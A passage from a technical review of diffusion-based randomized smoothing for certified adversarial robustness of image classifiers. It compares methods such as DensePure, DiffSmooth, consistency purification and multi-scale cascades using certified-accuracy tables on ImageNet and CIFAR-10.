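| Classifier trained on noisy images (2019) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Best earlier result at each radius | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Denoised smoothing (2020) | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Diffusion smoothing (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Diffusion smoothing does much better than earlier methods at radii 0.5 and 1.0. Carlini and colleagues write that it beats classifiers trained for smoothing up to radius 2.0, but in their table earlier methods score slightly higher at 1.5 and 2.0. With 1,000 test images the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the results at those two radii are nearly tied. At 3.0 diffusion smoothing is clearly worse.

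Diffusion smoothing also has much higher clean accuracy than the earlier methods in the comparison. It reaches 82.8% at a noise level of 0.25, where none of them exceeded 68%, and 60.0% at a noise level of 1.0. The earlier method with the best result at radius 3.0 had a clean accuracy of only 49.8%, yet it certified 23.4% of images at that radius, compared with 13.1% for diffusion smoothing. Its weakness at large radii therefore comes from inconsistent votes. At a noise level of 1.0, certifying a radius of 3.0 requires the right class to win about 99.9% of the votes, and diffusion smoothing often gets the right answer by a smaller majority.

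Some of the shortfall in the last column may also come from the small number of votes. With 10,000 votes and the usual $\alpha$ of 0.001, an image loses its certificate at radius 3.0 if more than three votes go to other classes. With 100,000 votes, the limit would be about 100.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *DensePure* with the same diffusion model and classifier on ImageNet, and got noticeably higher certified accuracy than the original: 74.0% at radius 0.5, 47.0% at 1.5 and 19.0% at 3.0. Differences of a few points between papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

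For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and a vision transformer (ViT), a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The ViT's developers had pretrained it on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, where it reaches 97.9% accuracy. Together, the two models certified 76.7% of the test set at radius 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5, 45.3% at 0.75 and 32.1% at 1.0. The best earlier results were 74.9%, 63.4%, 52.4% and 39.8%, so the new method led only at the smallest radius. One likely reason for the weaker result is that CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels. A denoiser can average out much of the noise between neighbouring pixels when an object covers many of them, as in a 224 × 224 photograph, but these small images give it far fewer pixels to average.

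### The forerunner

Carlini and colleagues credit the idea to Lee (2021), in the workshop paper *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function*. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) also credits Lee with first exploring the connection between diffusion models and randomized smoothing. Earlier, Saremi and Srivastava (2020) took a related approach in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*. They trained a network to approximate the energy function of noisy data (essentially the negative logarithm of its probability density) and used it for robust classification.

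Lee used a score network, the core of a type of generator closely related to diffusion models. The score of a noisy image $y$ is the gradient of $\log p_\sigma(y)$, where $p_\sigma$ is the probability density of images with noise at level $\sigma$. It points in the direction in which $y$ would become a more probable noisy image. The denoiser moves the image in that direction:

$$\hat{x}(y) = y + \sigma^2\,\nabla_y \log p_\sigma(y)$$

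Lee proves that no denoiser has a lower mean squared error than the one that adds $\sigma^2$ times the score to $y$. This is the same step as a diffusion model's one-shot estimate. The score equals the expected noise in $y$ divided by $-\sigma^2$, so adding $\sigma^2$ times the score subtracts the expected noise.

A single score network worked for all noise levels. With a second, multi-step denoising procedure, it also handled Laplace and uniform noise, which give certificates for the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values).

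Lee tested the one-step version with the same standard classifiers that Salman and colleagues used. On ImageNet it certified 41% at radius 0.5 and 24% at 1.0, which is 8 and 10 points more than Salman's white-box denoiser, even though the score network was trained without a classifier. On CIFAR-10 the two were about equal up to radius 1.0, and the score network did worse at larger radii.

### Better denoiser or better classifier?

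Accuracy on ImageNet rose from Lee's 41% to 71% in about a year. Carlini and colleagues attribute the earlier method's lower accuracy to the diffusion models available at the time, which they think were not good enough. But they also replaced the ResNet-50 with BEiT-Large, a much stronger classifier trained on more data.

CIFAR-10 allows a fairer comparison because some experiments on it change one part at a time. Carlini and colleagues repeated their experiment with a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network with 36 million parameters, trained only on CIFAR-10, that reached 95.2% accuracy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran the method with an ordinary ResNet-110, the architecture used in the two older experiments. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

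| Denoiser | Classifier | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom denoiser, white-box (2020) | ResNet-110 | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| Score network (2021) | ResNet-110 | 60 | 42 | 28 | 19 |
| Diffusion model (2022) | ResNet-110 | 62.0 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| Diffusion model (2022) | Wide-ResNet | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Diffusion model (2022) | ViT with extra data | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

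On CIFAR-10 at small radii, most of the improvement over Lee came from the classifier. At radius 0.5, replacing the score network with the diffusion model adds about 4 points, and replacing the classifier adds 17 more, 10 of which come from the Wide-ResNet without any extra training data. At radius 1.0 the split is more even, with 6 points from the denoiser and 7 from the classifier. Lee had already reported in an appendix that, among four classifiers used with the same score network, the more accurate ones certified more images.

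The denoiser seems to matter more on ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues tested diffusion smoothing with a Wide-ResNet trained on ImageNet alone, at a noise level of 0.25. It certified 67% of images at radius 0.25 and 48% at 0.75, compared with 56% and 30% for Lee's combination with a ResNet-50. The better denoiser can't explain all of that gain, because the Wide-ResNet is also a stronger classifier than the ResNet-50. BEiT-Large reached 76% at radius 0.25 in the same test.

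A defender without extra data therefore gets good results from diffusion smoothing, but not record ones. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the Wide-ResNet's 55.7% is well above the older denoisers and below the 60.4% of the best specially trained classifier that used no extra data. (Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on denoised images closes this gap, at the price of some training.)

### Why one step beat many random ones

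A diffusion model generates a sharp image over hundreds of steps. At each step, it computes the estimate $\hat{x}$, mixes it with the current noisy image, and adds fresh noise that is slightly weaker than before. When the process starts from pure noise, it gives much better images than a single call to the model.

The full diffusion process is worse at denoising a particular image than a single call to the model. In examples that Carlini and colleagues show at a noise level of 1.0, one call produces a blurry picture that is mostly faithful to the original, while the full process produces a sharp, realistic picture with details missing from the original, and sometimes of a different object. They argue that the noisy copy contains all the available information about the original, and that each further step can only destroy some of it by adding noise.

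A made-up example shows how the random steps lower the vote. Suppose that 70% of the clean images that could have produced a noisy copy show a wolf and 30% show a husky. A perfect random sampler returns a sharp picture of a husky in 30% of runs, and a perfect classifier then votes for "husky". The sampler's random choice of image has in effect made part of the classification decision. A classifier given the blurry average instead could vote for "wolf" every time, provided that it can handle the blur.

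Carlini and colleagues support this point only with example pictures, but Xiao and colleagues later measured the effect. On ImageNet at a noise level of 0.25, more random steps lowered certified accuracy when each noisy copy went through the sampler once. More steps raised certified accuracy when Xiao and colleagues denoised each copy many times and took a majority vote over the results, which is the idea behind *DensePure*. In the example above, such a vote would almost always return "wolf".

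Another reason to avoid many steps, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), is that the network's errors accumulate from one step to the next. However, one type of stepwise method does better than a single call, which suggests that accumulated error is not the main problem.

### Why a deterministic sampler beat one step

Some newer samplers add no fresh noise between steps, so the same noisy copy always gives the same result. Carlini and colleagues tried one of these, the EDM sampler, on CIFAR-10 with 18 steps, starting from the noise level in the copy. The table shows the percentage of denoised copies that the classifier got right in their test, with no attack and apparently without a vote. This is also the average percentage of votes that would go to the right class.

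| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One call | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| Wide-ResNet | Deterministic sampler | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| ViT | One call | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| ViT | Deterministic sampler | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

The deterministic sampler was better in every case. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the random steps were harmful because they added fresh noise. That explains why the deterministic sampler avoids the harm, but not why it beats a single call. Extra steps, random or not, cannot add information about the original image. But they can turn the same information into a sharp image like those the classifier was trained on, and the classifier may handle such an image much better than a blurry one.

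The table fits this explanation. The gains are largest at high noise levels, where a single call gives the blurriest images, and for the Wide-ResNet, which copes less well with noised and denoised images. With sharper images, the Wide-ResNet nearly matches the ViT at noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0. Much of the ViT's apparent advantage as a stronger classifier therefore seems to come from its tolerance for blur.

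Blur may also explain the weak results at large radii. Carlini and colleagues suspect that at high noise levels the diffusion model generates content from the wrong class, but all their certified results used one-call denoising, which they say mostly blurs the image and keeps its content. At a noise level of 1.0, the deterministic sampler raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy by 18 points with no change to the classifier, so much of the loss at that level came from the form of the denoised image.

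The comparison does not include certified accuracy, which depends on how the votes are distributed over the images as well as on their average. Measuring it would have taken a lot of computation, because the sampler calls the diffusion model 35 times per copy, or 3.5 million times to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 copies.

### Training on many noise levels

A diffusion model called once at a single noise level does the same job as the custom denoisers of Salman and colleagues. To find out why it does the job better, Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the noise used in training. They measured how often the ViT classified images correctly after one call to each model. The table gives the main results in percent. Its first row combines three models, each trained and tested at one noise level.

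| Noise levels in training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level used in the test | 79.0 | 60.1 | 35.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| All levels from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| The full range of a diffusion model | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

A diffusion model trained on a single noise level does worse than the standard one, even at that level. At a noise level of 0.5, the model trained only on that level gives 60.1% accuracy, and the standard model gives 72.3%. The single-level models also do poorly at other levels. The one trained at 0.25 gives 16.2% at 0.5, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

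Lee had found the same thing with score networks: a network trained on many noise levels certified more images than networks trained on one level each. Lee's explanation is that strong noise fills regions of image space that contain few training images, which helps the network estimate the score of images unlike the training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because weaker noise helps too. The seventh model in the 2022 experiment trained on levels from 0 to 0.25, with nothing stronger than the test noise, and scored 84.5% at 0.25, compared with 79.0% for the specialist. Perhaps the network learns fine detail from lightly noisy images, where it is still visible, and reuses that knowledge when the noise is heavier.

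All seven models were diffusion models, so the experiment isolates the effect of the training noise. It does not measure how much diffusion models also gain over the older denoisers from their different architecture. The result still supports training one network on a wide range of noise levels when a defender builds a denoiser from scratch, even if the defence will use only one of those levels.

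## Repeated denoising and local voting: DensePure and DiffSmooth

Diffusion smoothing runs its denoiser and classifier once for each noisy copy of the image. *DensePure* and *DiffSmooth* spend more computation on each copy so that more copies get the same label, which increases the certified radius. *DensePure* applies randomized denoising to each copy many times and takes a majority vote over the resulting labels. *DiffSmooth* denoises each copy once, adds a little fresh noise to the result several times, and averages the classifier's outputs.

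### Where a random denoising run ends

Xiao and colleagues begin by working out what a perfect random sampler would return. Given a noisy image $z$ at noise level $\sigma$, it returns the clean image $x$ with density

$$q(x \mid z) \;\propto\; p(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-z\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of the training images. This is Bayes' rule. The sampler never returns an image that the training distribution rules out, and it favours images that are both common and close to $z$.

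To find out how much attack this tolerates, they replace the sampler with a simpler denoiser that always returns the single most probable image. Let $x_0$ be a clean image with the right label and $x'$ an image with a different label at distance $d$. The denoiser prefers $x_0$ as long as the attack moves the input towards $x'$ by less than

$$\frac{d}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{d}\,\log\frac{p(x_0)}{p(x')}$$

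If the two images are equally common, the boundary lies halfway between them. If $x_0$ is more common, the boundary moves towards $x'$. If $x_0$ is much rarer, the limit can fall below zero, and then the denoiser turns even the unattacked image into $x'$. Heavier noise strengthens this bias towards common images.

Every image with a wrong label contributes one flat boundary, and together these boundaries enclose a convex region around $x_0$. An attacked image outside this region may still lie in the region around another image of the same class, where it also gets the right label. The full safe region is the union of the regions around all images of that class, so it can be much larger than the one around $x_0$.

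*DensePure* takes its certified radii from the usual vote count, not from this result, because finding the largest ball inside the union is NP-hard in general and would require knowing $p$. It also looks for the most probable label rather than the most probable image, because the most probable image can have a different label. For example, one very typical husky photograph may be more probable than any wolf photograph, even if wolves are more likely overall.

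### Voting over random runs

For each noisy copy, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the random sampler $K$ times with different random seeds.
2. Classify the $K$ denoised images with the unchanged classifier.
3. Count the most frequent label as the copy's single vote.

Xiao and colleagues use 40 runs of 10 steps each. Certified accuracy had almost levelled off by 40 runs.

In the earlier wolf and husky example, one run gives "wolf" 70% of the time, while the majority of 40 runs gives "wolf" more than 99% of the time. If every copy were like this at $\sigma = 0.5$, the inner vote would raise the certified radius from 0.26 to at least 1.16. But if runs on most copies usually gave "husky", the inner vote would make that wrong answer just as consistent.

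In practice, the useful effect seems to dominate. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found higher certified accuracy on ImageNet with five runs than with one. When voting changed the outcome, it turned an abstention into a certified answer in the vast majority of cases.

### Why the certificate survives the inner vote

The base classifier includes the inner vote and its random seeds. The vote on each copy uses neither the original image nor the other copies, so copies of an attacked image go through the same rule. The probability $p_A$ is taken over both the outer noise and the random seeds. The same argument applies to *DiffSmooth*, which denoises each copy and averages over fresh noise.

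Forty runs on each of 10,000 copies give a defender 400,000 labels, but the 40 labels from one copy share the same outer noise and are not independent. Pooling all the labels as if they were independent would give a falsely tight confidence bound. The largest radius that can be certified therefore still depends on the 10,000 copies, and remains 1.60 at $\sigma = 0.5$.

### What repeated denoising gains

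Xiao and colleagues compared *DensePure* with diffusion smoothing on 500 ImageNet images, using the same diffusion model and BEiT-Large classifier for both. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | Clean | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One denoising call | 82.0 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
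| DensePure | 84.0 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, and the gains are larger at radii of 1.0 and above, as expected from a method that mainly makes the votes more consistent.

On CIFAR-10 with the ViT, *DensePure* certified 76.6% at radius 0.25, 64.6% at 0.5, 50.4% at 0.75 and 37.4% at 1.0. That is 3 to 9 points above the single-call results that Xiao and colleagues measured. But Carlini and colleagues had reported higher single-call results for the same type of classifier. Compared with those, the gain is about zero at radius 0.25, 2 points at 0.5 and 5 points at the two larger radii, so it is unclear whether *DensePure* helps much at small radii on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues measured the higher single-call results, and *DensePure* improves on both sets.

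Weaker classifiers seem to benefit more. On CIFAR-10, at a noise level of 0.25 and radius 0.75, the gain was 13 points for a Wide-ResNet (from 37% to 50%) and 9 for the ViT. Each random run produces a sharp image, so this fits the earlier explanation that the Wide-ResNet performs poorly on blurry images.

The drawback of *DensePure* is the amount of computation it needs. Forty runs of 10 steps take 400 diffusion calls per noisy copy, or four million per ImageNet image, compared with 10,000 for diffusion smoothing. Zhang and colleagues measured 553 seconds for 10,000 calls on one graphics card while testing *DiffSmooth*, so four million calls would take about 61 hours at that speed. A smaller version with 10 runs of two steps, or 20 calls per copy, still beat a single call on ImageNet with two convolutional classifiers.

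### DiffSmooth: averaging around the denoised image

Classifying the 10,000 denoised copies with a ResNet-50 took only 11 seconds. *DiffSmooth* therefore repeats the classification instead of the denoising. It denoises the copy $z$ once, adds fresh noise at a level $\sigma'$ no higher than $\sigma$, and averages the class probabilities over $m$ noisy versions:

$$h(z) = \arg\max_c \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} F_c\big(D(z)+\delta_i'\big), \qquad \delta_i' \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma'^2 I)$$

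$F_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$. The main experiments use $m = 21$, and the winning class counts as one vote.

The denoised copies of an image differ slightly from one another, and these small errors can flip the label where the decision boundary is irregular. Averaging predictions over noisy versions of each denoised copy smooths out the irregularities, because the noisy versions of two similar copies come from heavily overlapping regions. If the classifier is wrong in small scattered patches that cover 20% of the area around the original, a single prediction on each denoised copy is right about 80% of the time, while an average over 21 points is almost always right. Averaging doesn't help if the denoiser has produced a convincing image of the wrong class, because the classifier also predicts the wrong class for the points around that image.

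Zhang and colleagues support the assumption of small errors with a theorem that bounds the distance between the original and the output of a random sampler. But the bound is never smaller than the typical length of the noise, so it can't show that the errors are small. Their experiments are better evidence. When they added the local noise directly to the noisy copies, with no denoiser, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57% to 32% at $\sigma' = 0.25$ and to 2% at $\sigma' = 0.5$. Averaging helps only after the denoiser has removed most of the original noise.

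### The need for a classifier trained on noise

Because of the fresh noise, *DiffSmooth* needs a classifier that recognises noisy images, whereas *DensePure* does not. All the published *DiffSmooth* results use classifiers trained on noisy images, some also with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BEiT-Large on noisy images for 30 passes through the training set. The certificate would also hold for an ordinary classifier, but the method would probably certify much less because ordinary classifiers handle noise badly. *DiffSmooth* therefore uses an off-the-shelf diffusion model but can't be expected to work well with every classifier, and it doesn't suit customers of a commercial service who can't control how the classifier is trained.

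The requirement is milder than in ordinary randomized smoothing because $\sigma'$ can stay low when $\sigma$ is high. A BEiT-Large model fine-tuned only at a noise level of 0.25 reached a certified accuracy of 76.6% at radius 0.5, 63.2% at 1.0, 52.8% at 1.5 and 20.0% at 3.0. These figures are within 5 points of the best in the table below, so one round of fine-tuning can be enough for several smoothing levels.

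The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent. The first row repeats the original results of Carlini and colleagues.

| BEiT-Large classifier | Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One denoising call | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Trained on noise | No denoiser | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
| Trained on noise | One denoising call | 60.2 | 43.8 | 31.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 |
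| Trained on noise | DiffSmooth | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |

With the same noise-trained classifier, *DiffSmooth* is 13 to 21 points better than a single denoising call. Zhang and colleagues credit local smoothing for this, but part of the gain comes from the fresh noise and the remainder from averaging. Denoising alone makes this classifier worse than using no denoiser at all, probably because it was trained on noisy images, and the fresh noise corrects that mismatch. A comparison with the ordinary BEiT-Large is more useful to a defender. *DiffSmooth* beats it by 6 to 15 points, or by 3 to 7 using the higher single-call results of Xiao and colleagues.

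On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, the best version, which used adversarial training on noisy images and extra data, reached a certified accuracy of 76.2% at radius 0.25, 65.6% at 0.5 and 43.6% at 1.0. A single denoising call with the best of the noise-trained classifiers reached 69.9%, 55.0% and 37.4% at the same radii.

### Network calls per image

On ImageNet with BEiT-Large, *DensePure* scores 1 to 5 points higher than *DiffSmooth*, which is a small difference given that the results come from separate studies. The two methods differ far more in computation. The table lists network calls per certified ImageNet image, excluding the small initial sample used to pick the candidate class.

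| Method | Diffusion model | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion smoothing | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| DensePure | 4,000,000 | 400,000 |
| DiffSmooth, m = 21 | 10,000 | 210,000 |
| DiffSmooth, 2,000 copies and m = 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

With a ResNet-50, certifying one image took 776 seconds at $m = 21$ and 564 seconds at $m = 1$. The added time would be greater with BEiT-Large, which is much slower to run.

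The version in the last row still certified 75.6% at radius 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0 with BEiT-Large, more than Carlini and colleagues reported for diffusion smoothing with five times as many denoising calls. At radius 1.5 it certified 40.1%, down from 53.0% with 10,000 copies. Most of this drop comes from the ceiling on the certified radius. At $\sigma = 0.5$, 2,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 1.35, so certifying radius 1.5 requires heavier noise.

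### Consistency models: a sharp image in one call

Repeated sampling would be unnecessary if a single call to the denoiser returned a sharp and faithful image. *Consistency Purification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a data set of two points, +1 and −1. If the noisy value is 0.5 and the noise level is 1, one-shot denoising returns the average of the possible originals, about 0.46, which is not a data point. A deterministic sampler follows a path to +1 but needs many calls. A consistency model learns to map any point on such a path to its endpoint in one call.

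The result is realistic, but its content may have changed, because the consistency model was trained to generate images rather than recover a particular one. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model to keep its output close to the original as measured by LPIPS, which compares images using the features of a pretrained network. The fine-tuning uses neither labels nor the classifier being defended. Fine-tuning with squared pixel error instead brought almost no gain and made the outputs less realistic, presumably because it pulls them back towards the blurry average.

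The tests used the ViT on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each image. EDM is the newer diffusion model from which the consistency model was distilled. The figures are percentages.

| Denoiser | Clean | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older diffusion model, one call | 87.6 | 73.6 | 55.6 | 39.2 | 29.6 |
| EDM, one call | 87.4 | 76.2 | 58.8 | 40.8 | 32.4 |
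| EDM, deterministic sampler | 89.6 | 77.0 | 60.4 | 42.6 | 34.0 |
| Consistency model, one call | 90.4 | 77.2 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuned consistency model, one call | 90.2 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |

The consistency model matches the deterministic sampler with a fraction of the compute. But its certified accuracy is only 1 or 2 points higher than that of a single call to EDM, so much of its lead over the older diffusion model comes from starting with a better diffusion model. Fine-tuning adds another 1 to 3 points. The fine-tuned model is close to *DensePure* on CIFAR-10 and uses one denoising call per copy instead of 400.

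The evidence on larger images is limited. Li and colleagues had no public consistency model for ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels and lacked the resources to train one. On 100 ImageNet images at 64 × 64 pixels, the fine-tuned model certified 21% at radius 0.25, compared with 15% for one-shot denoising. This difference could be due to chance.

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) applies the same idea to classification itself. It trains a model to treat the clean and noisy images on one diffusion path as having the same content, then to predict the class in one step. It reports better results than classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation of diffusion-based methods, but the defender has to train a new model instead of reusing an existing one.

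## Choosing the noise level for each input

*DensePure* and *DiffSmooth* make the votes more consistent at a given noise level, but the defender still has to fix that level before seeing any image. Some images remain recognisable under heavy noise and others don't. Choosing the level separately for each image would therefore help, but doing so without losing the certificate is difficult.

### What a single noise level gives up

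Carlini and colleagues report their ImageNet results separately for each noise level. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

| Noise level σ | Clean | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The diffusion smoothing results given earlier are the best in each column and come from three different systems. The system with 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has 0% at radius 1.0, and getting any certificates at radius 2.0 means giving up 23 points of clean accuracy. Jeong and Shin point out in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that the combined curve doesn't describe any actual classifier, because it assumes someone already knows which noise level to use.

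The best level also differs from image to image. When Sun, Mao and Vechev compared several levels on CIFAR-10 in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, the one that gave the largest certified radius varied widely across test images. Heavy noise hurts some classes far more than others. In CIFAR-10 figures that Súkeník and colleagues cite, raising σ from 0.12 to 1.0 cut accuracy on cats from 67% to 22%, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at σ = 1.0.

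Many failures under heavy noise are abstentions rather than wrong answers. Súkeník and colleagues broke down the original CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 1.0 and found that the procedure abstained on 29% of images and mislabelled 24%. Abstentions are easy to detect, so a defender could retry those images with less noise.

### Why the image can't simply pick its own level

Several methods from 2020 and 2021 used gradient ascent to search for the noise level that gives each test image the largest radius. Their certificates are not valid, because an attacker who perturbs the image may also change the noise level chosen for it.

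Even a small change in the noise level matters, because the length of the noise is very predictable in high dimensions. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 × 224 colour image has a length of about 194, which varies by only about 0.35 from draw to draw. At σ = 0.495, the length is about 192. A base classifier could give the right label to every point more than 193 away from the original image and a wrong label to every closer point. An attacker who lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.495 would then cut the right label's share of the votes from more than 99% to less than 1%, even if the image had hardly changed.

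No real network behaves like this, but the certificate has to hold for every possible base classifier. For an image with 99.9% of the votes, the lowest noise level that Súkeník and colleagues can allow nearby is 0.953 times the image's own level on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 times on ImageNet. These limits rule out switching between 0.25 and 0.5.

They also built a valid method that stays within this limit. It uses more noise for images that lie far from their nearest neighbours in the training set, and the level changes by at most 1% or 2% per unit of distance. On CIFAR-10, it certified more images than a constant level when the noise was light (0.12 or 0.25), but generally did worse at 0.5. The calculation was too numerically unstable for ImageNet. A survey, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), found no notable improvement over a constant level.

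Another early approach divided the input space into regions, each with one fixed noise level, and kept every certified ball within a single region. This is mathematically sound, but the system created the regions as test images arrived and had to store them. Its outputs therefore depended on the order of the images, which an attacker might be able to manipulate. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition camera at a secure building, where a restart would erase the regions and the guarantees from the previous session.

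### Multi-scale smoothing: start with the heaviest noise

Jeong and Shin use a short list of fixed levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and try them in order:

1. Run the usual vote at the highest level.
2. If one label has more than half of the votes, return it and stop.
3. Otherwise repeat the vote at the next lower level.
4. If no level produces a majority, abstain.

An attack can make this cascade stop at a different level, so the certificate has to cover the choice of level as well as the final vote. Each vote uses a constant σ, which limits how fast its shares can change as the image moves. Suppose that the cascade stops at level $\sigma_k$ with the label $A$. Jeong and Shin prove that the answer stays the same for every attack shorter than

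$$R = \min\left\{\sigma_k\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{k,A}),\;\; \min_{j>k,\; c\neq A}\, \sigma_j\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p_{j,c})\right\}$$

Here $p_{j,c}$ is the share of votes for label $c$ at level $\sigma_j$. The first term is the usual radius, within which $A$ keeps its majority at level $\sigma_k$. The second is the distance an attacker would have to move the input to give another label a majority at one of the heavier levels, which would make the cascade stop too early and return that label. If $A$ gains a majority at a heavier level, the cascade still returns $A$. In practice, the formula uses a lower confidence bound on the vote share of $A$ and upper bounds on those of the other labels.

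For example, suppose that at σ = 1.0 "wolf" gets 45% of the votes and "husky" gets 35%. No class has a majority, so the cascade moves on to σ = 0.5, where "wolf" gets 90%. That vote alone would certify a radius of 0.64. But an attack of length 0.39 could raise "husky" to half of the votes at σ = 1.0, so the certified radius is only 0.39.

The cascade suits diffusion smoothing because one diffusion model can handle every noise level. It works less well with a separate noise-trained classifier for each level. On CIFAR-10, a three-level cascade of such classifiers had a clean accuracy of 70.7%, compared with 87.0% for the σ = 0.25 classifier alone. With a shared diffusion model and classifier, the cascade reached 80.5%, compared with 89.5% for σ = 0.25 alone. Jeong and Shin suggest that separately trained classifiers disagree with one another more often.

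### What the cascade gains on ImageNet

The classifier in these experiments was a CLIP image encoder, fine-tuned to classify clean ImageNet images with 85.2% accuracy. The cascade used it without further changes. The table shows certified accuracy in percent with 10,000 votes per level.

| Noise levels | Clean | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 alone | 78.8 | 61.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
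| 0.5 alone | 65.8 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 23.6 | 0 |
| 1.0 alone | 30.6 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 12.6 |
| Cascade of 0.5 and 0.25 | 75.0 | 52.6 | 39.0 | 22.8 | 0 |
| Cascade of all three | 69.0 | 42.4 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 14.6 |
| Cascade of all three, tuned denoiser | 72.5 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 19.9 | 14.1 |

The two-level cascade improves clean accuracy by 9 points over σ = 0.5 alone and stays within a point of it everywhere else.

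The three-level cascade beats σ = 1.0 at every radius, and Jeong and Shin highlight the rise in clean accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5% with the tuned denoiser. But 30.6% is an unusually low baseline. Carlini and colleagues reached 60.0% at the same noise level with the same diffusion model and the stronger BEiT-Large classifier. A defender could also use σ = 0.5 alone, which certifies 12 points more than the untuned three-level cascade at radius 1.0 and 10 points more at radius 0.5. The reason to add the third level is that it provides some certificates at radius 2.0.

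Some of the loss comes from stopping too early. Suppose an image gets 60% of the votes for the right label at σ = 1.0 and would get 99% at σ = 0.5. The cascade stops at 1.0 and certifies a radius of at most 0.25, whereas σ = 0.5 alone would have certified 1.16. A wrong majority is worse, because the cascade returns it without trying the lower noise levels. On CIFAR-10, voting only at σ = 1.0 gave neither a correct majority nor a confident error for 43.8% of images, and a wrong majority for 7.6%. The cascade cut the 43.8% to 5.0% but raised the 7.6% to 14.5%, since each extra level can also return a wrong majority.

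### Tuning the denoiser to be less confident

To reduce these errors, Jeong and Shin fine-tune the diffusion model but not the classifier. They add two terms to the diffusion model's usual training loss. One is the squared difference between the classifier's probabilities for a denoised image and the correct label. They exclude denoised images from this term if the classifier gets them wrong with high confidence, because the denoiser may have produced a realistic picture of another class.

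The other term deals with those cases by comparing the predictions for two noisy copies of the same image after denoising. If both copies get the same wrong label, the term pushes one of the two predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes. This is meant to turn a confident mistake into a split vote, so that the cascade moves on to a lower noise level.

On ImageNet, tuning added 3.5 points of clean accuracy to the three-level cascade and changed the other results by less than 2 points. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 21.7% to 25.0% at radius 1.0 and from 11.8% to 16.2% at radius 1.5, but clean accuracy fell by one point and confident errors rose from 14.5% to 16.8%. Using the second term alone reduced confident errors to 11.4% and raised clean accuracy to 83.9%, but lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 to 19.8%. The two terms therefore have opposing effects,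 and combining them mainly improves certified accuracy at larger radii.

The tuning needs labelled images and gradients through the classifier, so a customer of a commercial service would have to train against a surrogate classifier. At test time, the cascade needs a full round of votes for each noise level it tries. Sun and colleagues measured an average of 20 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 14 seconds for a single level and 42 seconds for an image that needs all three.

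### Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing: a fixed budget

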